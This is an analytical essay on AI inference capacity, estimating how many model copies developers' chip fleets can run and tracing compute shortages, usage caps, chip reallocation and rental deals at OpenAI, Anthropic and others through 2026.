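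Holden Karnofsky made an early version of this calculation in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, using figures based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 per second. At that rate, 10^30 operations would run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the computing power used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That was over 1,000 times the number of people who worked at Intel or Google. Karnofsky also expected the copies to earn money that could pay for more hardware.

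Karnofsky's answer is sensitive to both assumptions. He assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and that training takes ten times the computation in its central estimate of what developers could afford by 2036. Using the central figure for either one would cut the number of copies tenfold. He notes that using the report's central assumptions throughout would instead increase the number, because human-level AI would then arrive later and need more training. The calculation also overstates the number of copies by counting only arithmetic, since chips running a model can spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's inference uses only 5–30% of a chip's arithmetic capacity.

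Dario Amodei estimates fewer copies, each working faster. In a 2024 essay, he wrote that a developer could reuse the resources that trained a powerful AI to run "millions of instances of it", each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeated this estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 and said it matched the size that clusters were projected to reach by about 2027. Human thinking speed is about 8 tokens per second, so each instance would produce 80 to 800 tokens per second, as much as 2 to 24 of the copies in the table.

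The 2024 post that predicted an extreme compute overhang based its estimate on a real model and cluster. Meta had trained Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, on about 24,000 H100s. One H100 could run it at about 2,000 tokens per second, enough for 50 copies at 40 tokens per second each, so the whole cluster could run 1.2 million copies. This method is better than counting arithmetic operations because it uses the chip's actual output. But Llama 3 70B has a fourteenth as many parameters as Kimi K2.6 and was far from human-level. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that a much more capable model would have a similar ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run it.

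The ratio could rise or fall. Developers can often reduce the compute needed to run a model by doing more training, for instance by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI estimates that a tenfold increase in training compute can reduce inference compute roughly tenfold at the same level of performance, within a limited range. A developer that expects heavy use has good reason to make this trade, and could then run more copies. The ratio falls if the gains come from using more compute on each task, according to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025).

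### What could make the number small?

The existing fleet may not suit the new model. SemiAnalysis ran the same test of DeepSeek R1 on three Nvidia chips, with 8,000 tokens of input and 50 tokens per second for each user. The newest chip, the B300, produced 1,779 tokens per second per chip. The older H200 produced 982 (*Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*), and the H100 produced only 74 (*Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*). The H100 and H200 are equally fast at arithmetic, so the difference between them must come mostly from memory. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek R1 takes up about 670 gigabytes, which is more than the 640 gigabytes in a standard server with eight H100s.

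Operators can get around this by spreading a model over more servers. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports running DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s in 12 eight-chip servers. Each server produced 22,300 output tokens per second, compared with about 600 for eight chips in the SemiAnalysis test. The results aren't directly comparable, because the LMSYS inputs were only a quarter as long and its users may have received tokens more slowly. But the gap is large enough to suggest that older chips can run a large model quite well if an operator links enough of them and has the software to coordinate them.

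Much larger models would run slowly even on new racks. The weights of a model with 20 trillion parameters, at half a byte each, would take up 10 of the 13.4 terabytes of memory in a GB200 rack. Reading them from memory would take about 58 milliseconds per token at the bandwidth that Epoch AI's calibration implies. Each copy would therefore generate at most 17 tokens per second, or perhaps 50 with speculative decoding. A company might have to link several racks to serve such a model at a reasonable speed.

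The number of copies falls furthest when a very large model also has a lot of text in its context. In reply to the 2024 post, one reader imagined a model with 100 trillion parameters in which each copy's stored results took up 1% as much memory as the weights, which is about the proportion for Kimi K2.6 at 128,000 tokens. At one byte per parameter, each copy would need a terabyte for its stored results. All the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 had about 800,000 terabytes of memory, so they could have run at most 800,000 copies, and a company with a tenth of the racks could have run at most 80,000. This may be the most realistic case in which the capacity-lag argument could hold for the total number of copies as well as for the shortage. The company would still have several times as many copies as there are people working at the leading developers.

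Even millions of virtual researchers might make slow progress if nobody can divide up the work and combine the results, according to a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell that Epoch AI summarises. Besides limiting what the copies achieve, coordination can reduce how many can run, because it uses computing capacity. If each copy on a project had to read a 120-token note from each of 1,000 others, its input would grow by 120,000 tokens. That would be enough to move it from the top row of the table to the bottom one and cut the number of copies 40-fold. Copies that work on separate tasks, like those serving different customers, avoid this extra computation.

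### A shortage with 14 million copies

Demand can be larger still, so none of this makes a shortage less likely. Epoch AI cites reports that some of Apple's software engineers could spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If all of the roughly 14 million software developers who use AI every day used that many, they would need about 4 billion tokens per second. At the lower usage reported at Meta, they would need only about 200 million per second.

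At the end of 2025, the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could have supplied 500 million tokens per second with inputs of 128,000 tokens. That would have been plenty for developers at Meta's level of use. At Apple's level, the chips would have met only an eighth of developers' demand, even while running about 14 million copies around the clock.

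## What has happened when demand outran the fleet?

When more people want to use a model than the company's chips can serve, the company has to ration access. In spring 2026, Lennart Heim told Scientific American that AI companies preferred usage caps to higher prices because caps give everybody some of the product.

A usage cap on its own is weak evidence of a shortage. Someone who uses an AI model ten times as heavily costs the company roughly ten times as much, Heim says, so a plan with a flat monthly fee needs a cap even when chips are plentiful. The evidence is stronger if the company suddenly tightens the cap when usage surges and loosens it when new chips arrive.

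### Early shortages, 2022 to 2025

The first shortages came with the first popular chatbots. They affected people using the companies' own apps and businesses using an API (application programming interface), which lets businesses send requests to a model from their own software and pay by the token.

| Release | Sign of the surge | Rationing | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | A million users in five days | OpenAI turned visitors away at busy times | At least two months, after which a $20 subscription bought priority |
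| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI warned of a severe shortage at launch | Caps on paying users' messages, at one point 25 every three hours | Several months, and OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for a month that November |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Top of Apple's US app chart within about a week | Limits on new accounts, then a halt to new API payments | Nearly three weeks for the halt |
| GPT-4o image generation, March 2025 | A million new users in one hour, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | Limits on images and a delayed launch for free users | About a week for the delay |

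ChatGPT's launch is a clear case of demand jumping without a jump in capability. OpenAI made ChatGPT by further training a model from its GPT-3.5 series, and developers had been able to use similar models for months. The new part was the free chat window that anyone could use.

The causes of the DeepSeek shortage are harder to separate. The company blamed cyberattacks when it limited new accounts, and a lack of server capacity when it stopped taking API payments. Its fleet was also small. In early 2025, it reported an average of about 1,800 chips for a day shortly after it started accepting payments again.

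The companies said little about how they closed these gaps. Altman said OpenAI would limit image generation while it worked to make the feature more efficient, so new chips may not have been the main remedy. The shortages of 2026 involved much larger fleets and are better documented.

### Agentic coding in early 2026

Use of AI agents surged in the winter of 2025–26, especially for coding, where an agent can write a program, run it and fix the errors. Traffic through OpenAI's API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October to 15 billion in late March, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times. By spring, about four million developers a week were using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

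That is a 2.5-fold rise in about half a year. If OpenAI's fleet had grown at the 3.4-fold annual rate that Epoch AI estimates for the world's inference capacity, it would have grown about 1.8-fold over that period, leaving traffic over a third higher than the new chips alone could handle. OpenAI may have added chips faster than average, and better software can get more tokens from each chip, so this comparison doesn't measure its actual shortage. But OpenAI was clearly short of compute. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she spent a lot of time looking for last-minute compute and that the company was giving up projects for lack of it. The video app Sora was one of those projects.

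The same figures can be used to estimate how many model copies can run during a shortage. OpenAI's 15 billion tokens a minute is 250 million a second. If that includes both the tokens the models read and the tokens they write, and they read between 8 and 25 tokens for each one they write, they were writing about 10 to 28 million tokens a second. If each copy wrote 35 tokens a second, roughly 270,000 to 800,000 copies were running at once, not counting ChatGPT.

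Anthropic had the larger jump. Its run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February and more than $30 billion by April, so about three-quarters of the increase came in the last two months. Anthropic (2026) reported the year-end and April figures when it announced a chip deal with Google and Broadcom. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic taps Google and Broadcom for yet more AI chips* (2026) dates the announcement to 6 April. Between the end of February and the announcement, the number of businesses spending at least $1 million a year on Claude doubled to over 1,000.

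Customers first noticed the strain through outages, which became common in mid-February. Over the 90 days to 8 April, the Claude API was working 98.95% of the time. That is almost 23 hours of downtime, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% uptime that software companies typically promise. The software company Retool preferred Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model for its agent product but switched to OpenAI because of the outages.

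An outage can come from a software fault as well as from a lack of chips, so these outage hours don't measure the capacity gap. But when Anthropic announced an expanded deal with Amazon, it said its growth had put an inevitable strain on its infrastructure, and it blamed consumer growth in particular for poor reliability at peak hours.

In late March Anthropic began to ration usage by time of day. Subscribers have one allowance for each five-hour session and another for the week. Between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, the session allowance now ran down faster, while the weekly one stayed the same. According to a statement reproduced by Geeky Gadgets, a consumer technology site, Anthropic expected about 7% of users to hit limits they wouldn't have hit before. Anthropic said efficiency gains had offset some of the effect.

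The peak period covered only 30 of the week's 168 hours. Anthropic advised users to run heavy background jobs at other times. It also temporarily doubled subscribers' usage limits outside peak hours, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Both measures suggest Anthropic was short of chips at the busiest times and had some to spare at others. Work that can wait until evening, including a developer's own experiments, is therefore less exposed to this kind of shortage than a customer's request at 9 a.m.

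Anthropic also reduced usage in ways that were harder for subscribers to see. It stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. It had already lowered a default setting for Claude's thinking, and it began steering users by default to Sonnet, a smaller model. The company may have had other reasons for each of these changes, but all would have saved compute.

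Other companies were rationing too, so Anthropic's cautious planning can't be the whole explanation:

- GitHub put new limits on its coding assistant Copilot on 10 April, citing rapid growth and intensive use.
- Windsurf, another coding tool, replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas in March.
- OpenAI began charging businesses for Codex by the token instead of by the message, and changed its $20 plan to favour short sessions over long ones.
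- Google had limited free access to Gemini 3 after a surge in November 2025, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*.

Chip rental prices rose as well. An hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its most advanced generation, cost $4.08 in April, up 48% from $2.75 two months earlier. If only one or two developers had underestimated demand, they could probably have rented what they needed from others without raising the market price so much. The changes in billing are more ambiguous, because companies might have switched to charging by the token anyway. A flat fee that suits people who ask a few questions a day loses money on customers who run agents for hours.

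Anthropic removed the peak-hour limits on 6 May, about six weeks after they began, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). On the same day it doubled the session allowance for Claude Code, its coding agent, and raised the API limits for its Opus models. Anthropic credited a deal to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, along with other recent deals. Demand had not fallen, since the company's revenue run rate reached $47 billion that month.

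Anthropic raised the limits immediately, although the SpaceX chips were due to arrive "within the month". It may have been confident enough of the delivery to do so early, or its earlier deals and efficiency gains may already have helped. Either way, it ended the worst of this rationing within weeks by getting access to chips that another company had already installed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

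In April 2026, during the shortage, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a "step change" in capability. The model was much better than earlier ones at finding weaknesses in software. Fortune (2026) had reported its existence in March after a data leak. Anthropic initially considered models of this class too dangerous to release widely, and gave access only to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme meant to help with cyberdefence.

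Only "a handful of organizations" could use the model at first, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was security, which is plausible because attackers could have used the same skills as defenders. Such tight rationing also looks like what the capacity-lag argument predicts for a model far better than its predecessors.

Capacity could have been a second reason. Anthropic was already struggling to serve its existing models, and Mythos Preview was expensive. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that the models that followed it in June cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That was less than half the Preview's price, so the Preview must have cost over $20 and $100 respectively. A high price may mean that a model needs a lot of compute,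 or just that the seller has no competitors.

The case therefore can't show whether Anthropic had enough chips for a general release in April, but it does show that a safety restriction can hide a capacity lag. A developer that holds a model back for two months to build safeguards also has two months to find chips, and Anthropic signed the SpaceX deal in that time. Customers still have to wait for the model, but nobody can tell how much of the wait a chip shortage would have caused.

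### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released the same day to a small number of Glasswing partners, but has much stronger safeguards against misuse.

This time Anthropic named capacity as a reason for limiting access. Subscribers could use Fable 5 as part of their plans for two weeks, after which they would have to buy usage credits, paying for each token on top of the subscription. The company said it would make the model a standard part of its plans again "when sufficient capacity allows us to do so", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*.

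The US government interrupted this plan after three days. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

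Anthropic then changed the terms for subscribers several times in three weeks. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) and the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026) recorded the changes as they happened. The Pro plan costs $20 a month, and Max costs $100 or $200. Team plans have standard and premium seats.

| From | Subscribers' access to Fable 5 | Main reason for the change |
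|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Included in paid plans, planned to end on 22 June | Launch |
| 12 June | None | Export controls |
| 1 July | Up to half of the weekly allowance, planned to end on 7 July | End of export controls |
| 8 July | Same terms, extended to 12 July | Backlash from users |
| 12 July | Same terms, extended to 19 July | Competition from OpenAI, according to Willison |
| 20 July | Max and premium Team seats: up to half of the weekly allowance, with no end date. Pro and standard Team seats: usage credits only | Disputed (see below) |

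The suspension shouldn't count towards a capacity lag, since more chips would not have shortened it. But it made demand harder to forecast, because Anthropic had only three days of use to learn from before it. Willison says the company had originally wanted a better idea of demand and available compute before committing to offer Fable 5 cheaply to subscribers.

Anthropic's account of the July changes fits the capacity-lag argument well. According to Android Authority, the company said that interest in the model had been much higher than expected, which made it difficult to predict how much compute the model would need, so it had widened access gradually as more capacity came online.

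Other evidence suggests that chips were only part of the reason. OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol was about as capable as Fable 5, and OpenAI seemed confident that it could keep offering the model to subscribers. Willison thought this made Anthropic's plan untenable, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription that left out the company's best model. He wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back its training to free up chips. The Decoder also thought competition probably explained the change of plan. If so, Anthropic could have supplied more of Fable 5 from the start by taking compute from other uses, but only did so once it risked losing customers.

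The July settlement was also less generous than it looked. Until 19 July, Anthropic gave Claude Code users a weekly allowance 50% above normal. As The Decoder pointed out, it ended that bonus on the day it made Fable 5 a permanent part of the Max plan. Max subscribers could spend up to half their allowance on Fable 5, so if the normal allowance is 100 units, their weekly limit for the model fell from 75 units to 50, a reduction of one third.

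Pro subscribers lost their included access altogether and received $100 in usage credits, under the terms of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* (2026). A typical coding request, with 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, would cost about 30 cents at Fable 5's prices, so $100 would pay for around 330 requests. The credits would last longer if the model could reuse text it had already processed, because Anthropic charges less for that.

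This shortage fell mainly on people paying a flat fee. Anyone willing to pay by the token could use Fable 5 from its first day, apart from the weeks of the suspension. Anthropic was rationing by price as well as by quantity, so a business with a valuable enough task could still buy access. Such a shortage would first prevent the uses worth least to the people paying for them.

It is hard to say when the Fable 5 shortage ended. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, the same terms were still in force in early December and applied to the model's successors, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Max subscribers could spend half of their weekly allowance on Fable models, which use up the allowance faster than other Claude models. Pro subscribers had to buy credits. Anthropic may still have been short of chips five months later, but the cap may also have become an ordinary way to sell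 a more expensive plan.

### The releases of autumn 2026

Between September and November, the three leading American developers released new flagship models. TecAdmin (2026), a site for system administrators, compiled the launch terms of the November models from the companies' pages. For most of these releases, safety restrictions are easier to identify than capacity limits.

According to OpenAI's launch announcement, GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organizations on 3 September and would reach paying ChatGPT users over the following days. OpenAI had given the model its highest cybersecurity risk rating, and the public version refused advanced cybersecurity requests. The delay of a few days could reflect caution about safety, a wish to add load gradually, or both, and it is too short to be strong evidence of a shortage of computing capacity.

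GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, followed on 17 November. OpenAI gave both the same cybersecurity rating and launched them with tighter safeguards, which it says also block some legitimate security research. Paying customers could use them in Codex and ChatGPT Work, but OpenAI left them out of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. That kept them from the company's largest group of users and must have saved a lot of compute. OpenAI might have made the same choice even with plenty of chips, though, because most everyday questions don't need its best model.

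Google first offered Gemini 4 Carbon, its most capable reasoning model, to people working on cyberdefence. It made the model generally available on 10 November, but only subscribers to its top plan could use it in the Gemini app. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.2 to verified organizations as a safety measure. It offered Fable 5.2, the version with full safeguards, to all paying customers on 9 November, though Pro subscribers again needed usage credits.

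Prices give some indication of whether these companies were short of chips:

| Model | Launch price per million tokens, input and output | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | 20% below Fable 5.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 and $40 | 20% below GPT-6 Astra |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $2 and $10 | Half the price Google set from 1 December |

A company that is turning customers away has little reason to cut its prices. Anthropic even temporarily gave some subscribers extra use of Fable models after the launch of Fable 5.2, the opposite of what it did in March. The simplest explanation is that none of the three expected a severe shortage at launch.

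However, competition could have forced the price cuts, and the cost of running the models may have fallen. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 writes up to 30% faster than its predecessor. In its October filing, Anthropic still said demand exceeded its available compute. The shortage of early 2026 had probably eased by November but not quite ended. Safety concerns clearly limited who could use Mythos 5.2 and what the public versions of the other models would do. Capacity may have limited which subscription plans included the new models, but the launch terms don't show whether it did.

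### Did capability jump, or only demand?

The shortages of 2026 are direct evidence about what follows a capability jump only if capability jumped along with demand.

Epoch AI's capability index combines scores from many benchmarks. The best model's score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, so the rise between them averaged about 16 points a year, close to the trend. On that trend, the best score would have risen by about 4 points between the end of 2025 and 6 April 2026, while Anthropic's run rate more than tripled.

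The index shows no sign of a capability jump large enough to explain the growth in demand on its own. A smaller jump could have happened between the two scores, which are a year apart, and the index may give little weight to the skills that agents need most.

Steady progress can still cause a sudden rise in demand if it takes a model past the point where using it is worthwhile. Suppose a job has *n* steps, an agent completes each step correctly with probability *r*, and one mistake ruins the whole job. The agent then succeeds with probability *r*^*n*. A person who tries the agent first pays for its tokens and for the time spent checking its work, and has to do the job by hand if it fails. Trying the agent saves money on average when

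*r*^*n* > Cost of tokens and checking ÷ Cost of doing the job by hand

Suppose a job has 50 steps and costs $100 to do by hand and $40 to hand to an agent and check. The agent is worth using if it succeeds more than 40% of the time. If it gets 98% of steps right, it finishes the job only 36% of the time and isn't worth using. At 98.5% it finishes 47% of the time, so an improvement of half a percentage point per step takes demand for the agent on this job from nothing to all of it. Real jobs vary in length and cost, so demand would rise more smoothly, but it could still rise very fast if many jobs had thresholds close together.

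People who start using agents use far more tokens than before, so a modest increase in the number of people who find agents worthwhile could overload a fleet built for chatbots.

This explanation fits the timing and the central role of coding agents in early 2026, but it isn't proven. Anthropic said its consumer growth in particular had hurt reliability, and many of those new users were probably not running coding agents. Some of its customers may also have switched from competitors, but switching can't explain the whole surge, since OpenAI's API traffic was rising quickly at the same time.

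The ChatGPT case of 2022 and the agent boom of 2026 support the claim that companies can't fully serve a sudden surge in demand, and that the effects last for weeks or months. They are only indirect evidence about a capability jump, which might cause a much larger surge. A twofold or threefold rise in demand over a few months was enough to cause the outages and peak-hour limits. A model that could do most of an engineer's job might increase demand tenfold or more.

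A capability jump might also cause less trouble than a product's unexpected popularity, because the developer sees the jump before the public does. Anthropic had Mythos Preview by March, about three months before it released Fable 5. OpenAI had no comparable warning that ChatGPT would attract a million people in five days. Three months is too short to build a data centre but long enough to rent chips or plan a staged release.

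Fable 5.2 is perhaps the best example of a large capability gain without a visible shortage. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, released in September. The index measures the share of real freelance projects an AI can complete to a standard that a client would accept. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, the score rose from 31.4% to 51.4%.

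These are Anthropic's own figures, and some of the other gains were smaller. Anthropic also already had a cap on Fable models, which would have held back part of any surge in demand. Even so, it released a model that could do more than twice as much of this freelance work as the previous one, cut the price by a fifth, and did not need to bring back peak-hour limits at launch. If demand for the new abilities takes months to build, Anthropic will have that time to add chips.

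## How fast can existing chips be moved to a new model?

In May 2026 Anthropic lifted its peak-hour limits after renting a data centre that another company had already filled with chips. A developer that needs chips for a new model can also switch off older models, close products, pause research or buy a company that owns chips. Switching a rack from one model to another probably takes minutes, while buying a company can take many months.

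How much a developer can gain by moving chips to a new model depends on how many chips it has and what they are doing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the fleets of five American developers at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents (H100e), which compare the amount of 8-bit arithmetic a chip can do with that of an Nvidia H100.

| Developer | Estimated fleet (H100e) | 90% interval |
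|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

The unit leaves out memory, so these figures are only a rough guide to inference capacity. The intervals are wide because developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they use, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI also had to guess how much of the parent company's fleet goes to its AI lab.

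### Replacing older models

To switch a rack to a new model, an operator stops sending it requests, waits for the current ones to finish, copies the new weights into the chips' memory and runs some tests. Developers don't seem to have published how long this takes across a whole fleet, but the copying should be quick. If storage can deliver 10 gigabytes per second to each rack (an invented figure), Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights would take 50 seconds to copy, and 10 terabytes would take about 17 minutes. An operator would probably switch a few racks at a time to keep the service running, so the whole fleet might take hours or days.

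Engineers also have to work out how to split the model across each type of chip and tune the software, but they can do that before the release.

The harder problem is what to do with the older model's users. Suppose 100 chips serve the older model, and the new one needs twice as much computing per token. If all the customers switch and use as many tokens as before, they will need 200 chips, so retiring the older model would make the shortage worse. Retiring it frees chips for new uses only if some of those customers leave, use fewer tokens or accept a smaller model.

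Business customers may also need time to switch because they have built and tested their own software around a particular model, and withdrawing it overnight could break their products. So a developer can load a new model onto its chips within days, but may have to keep some of them running older models for months.

### Closing products and limiting free use

OpenAI's video generator Sora is the clearest example of a developer closing a product to make room for a new model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI shut it down partly to move compute to coding and enterprise products built on a new model codenamed Spud. It scheduled the app and website to close on 26 April 2026 but kept the API open until September. The five extra months presumably gave businesses time to switch to another service, but they also meant that some of the chips were freed later.

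OpenAI hasn't said how many chips Sora used, so the number freed by closing it is unknown. OpenAI could also free those chips only once. A company that sells little besides its main models has fewer unpopular or unprofitable products to close, so it can free fewer chips this way.

Free use is easier to cut, because a developer can lower a usage limit the same day. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took up at most $640 million, or 7%, of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion. Ending free access entirely would have given paying customers at most 27% more capacity, and Anthropic would have lost a way to attract new ones. OpenAI could probably gain more, because so many people use ChatGPT without paying.

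### Moving research chips to customers

The chips used for research are the largest reserve a developer controls. At least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 900,000 H100 equivalents by the end of the year.

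Much of this work is easy to interrupt. The final training run for a model follows a long series of experiments and uses less than half of the research compute, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. A company can stop an experiment at any time. Engineers also save the state of a long training run at intervals, so they can pause it and resume later. Anthropic says it manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it could probably move many of these chips within days without signing a new contract.

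The table shows how this could affect a new model already running on half of a developer's inference chips. The half is an assumption, because developers don't publish how they divide them among models. The other shares come from the estimates above that inference uses 34% of compute at Anthropic, including free use, and 50% at OpenAI.

| Chips running the new model, out of every 100 the company has | Anthropic | OpenAI |
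|---|---|---|
| At first | 17 | 25 |
| After retiring all older models | 34 (2x) | 50 (2x) |
| After also moving half of the research chips | 67 (3.9x) | 75 (3x) |
| After also moving all of the research chips | 100 (5.9x) | 100 (4x) |

If the new model started on a tenth of the inference chips instead of half, all the multiples would be five times as large, but the number of chips at each later step would be the same. The Anthropic column also treats shares of spending as shares of chips, which is only approximately right because some of Anthropic's chips cost more than others.

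The earlier estimate that one company could run 140,000 to 5.7 million copies of a demanding new model was based only on inference chips. If the company stopped all research and used those chips for inference too, it could run two to three times as many copies.

A company would be reluctant to do this for long, because research produces its next model. The commentator Zvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI take over the work of improving AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Some of the "research" chips also run Claude for Anthropic's own staff, who would have to work without it if those chips were moved.

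Anthropic's spending in 2026 suggests that it values research very highly. The share of its compute spending that went to serving paying customers fell from at most 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% a year later, even though it was short of chips for customers. More efficient software probably explains part of the fall, but Anthropic could still have served more people by holding the share steady. Instead, it increased research spending about fivefold.

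The SpaceX deal suggests the same thing. Anthropic chose to pay SpaceX over a billion dollars a month for Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e of computing power. If two-thirds of Anthropic's end-2025 fleet was doing research, the company could have freed as much compute by moving a little over a third of its research chips.

### Renting chips from other companies

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX for Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is the best evidence of how quickly a developer can rent a large number of chips. Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026, in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, that it would use all of the site's capacity, which would give it over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts "within the month". Its other large deals were slower. Amazon was due to provide nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, and new capacity from Google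 and Broadcom would begin to arrive in 2027.

The same day, Anthropic raised the input limit for Opus models on its lowest API tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens per minute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic is increasing Claude Code usage limits*. Each customer's limit on that tier therefore rose about 17-fold, while Anthropic's total capacity grew much less.

Colossus 1 equaled about 24% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. Most of it was to run Claude for subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. If about a third of Anthropic's other chips were running inference, the deal increased its inference capacity by roughly 60–70%. For comparison, the company's revenue run rate that month was about 80% higher than its plan had implied.

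Elon Musk said he was willing to lease the site because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. SpaceX's prospectus described the deal as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity". Few companies have this much spare capacity, so another developer might not be able to make a similar deal as quickly.

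#### From $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion a month

On 20 May Anthropic said it would expand the arrangement to include Nvidia GB200 chips in Colossus 2, adding them throughout June, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), put the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in May and June. That comes to $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025.

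Anthropic and SpaceX signed and amended further agreements until October. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Hindustan Times, puts the total at up to $120.5 billion. It lists payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The earlier, confidential draft gave a total of $84.5 billion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

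The published terms don't give the number of chips, but another contract allows a rough estimate. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI thinks are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. If Anthropic pays the same rate, $3.1 billion a month would rent the equivalent of about 940,000 H100s, almost four-fifths of its fleet at the end of 2025. Only part of this increase counts as reallocation, because SpaceX is still expanding Colossus 2 and some of the chips will be new.

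SpaceX can also take the chips back. Musk said the initial lease was for only 180 days because SpaceX wanted to be able to reclaim the capacity if its own needs rose sharply (The Tech Portal, *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic*, 2026). The initial periods now run until January and March 2027, so with 90 days' notice the contracts could end around late April and late June at the earliest. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* points out that the $120.5 billion is a maximum that assumes neither company leaves early.

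This makes rented chips less dependable in a capability jump than in an ordinary shortage. If SpaceXAI developed a much better model, or found a much more profitable use for existing ones, it would want its chips back. Anthropic would have at least three months to replace them, but other developers might be looking for chips at the same time. According to Infobae, Musk said in November that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but he expected the opposite.

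#### What rental prices show

Most developers that need chips quickly have to compete with many other buyers for them. Rental prices for Blackwell chips rose 48% in two months in early 2026. That probably would not have happened if many of the chips had been idle, because their owners would have competed to rent them out.

The figure comes from the spot market, where customers rent chips for short periods. Many chips are on long contracts and never reach that market, so the average price of computing rose less. But long contracts also make chips harder to find. The cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and began requiring smaller customers to sign up for three years instead of one, according to The Decoder. A developer with an unexpected success cannot use chips on such contracts unless it persuades the customers to give them up.

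The price rise doesn't prove that every chip was busy. SpaceX had unused capacity that same spring, but leased it as a very large block to one customer. The spot price wouldn't reflect spare chips that an owner was holding for its own future models or for a deal like that.

High prices may not stop a successful developer from getting more chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent about $15 on serving customers and $19 on partner fees and marketing for every $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026. If partner fees and marketing had stayed the same, it could have paid more than five times as much for serving before losing money on the average sale. This leaves out research and other overheads, but it suggests that a developer with a very popular model could outbid most other users of the same chips.

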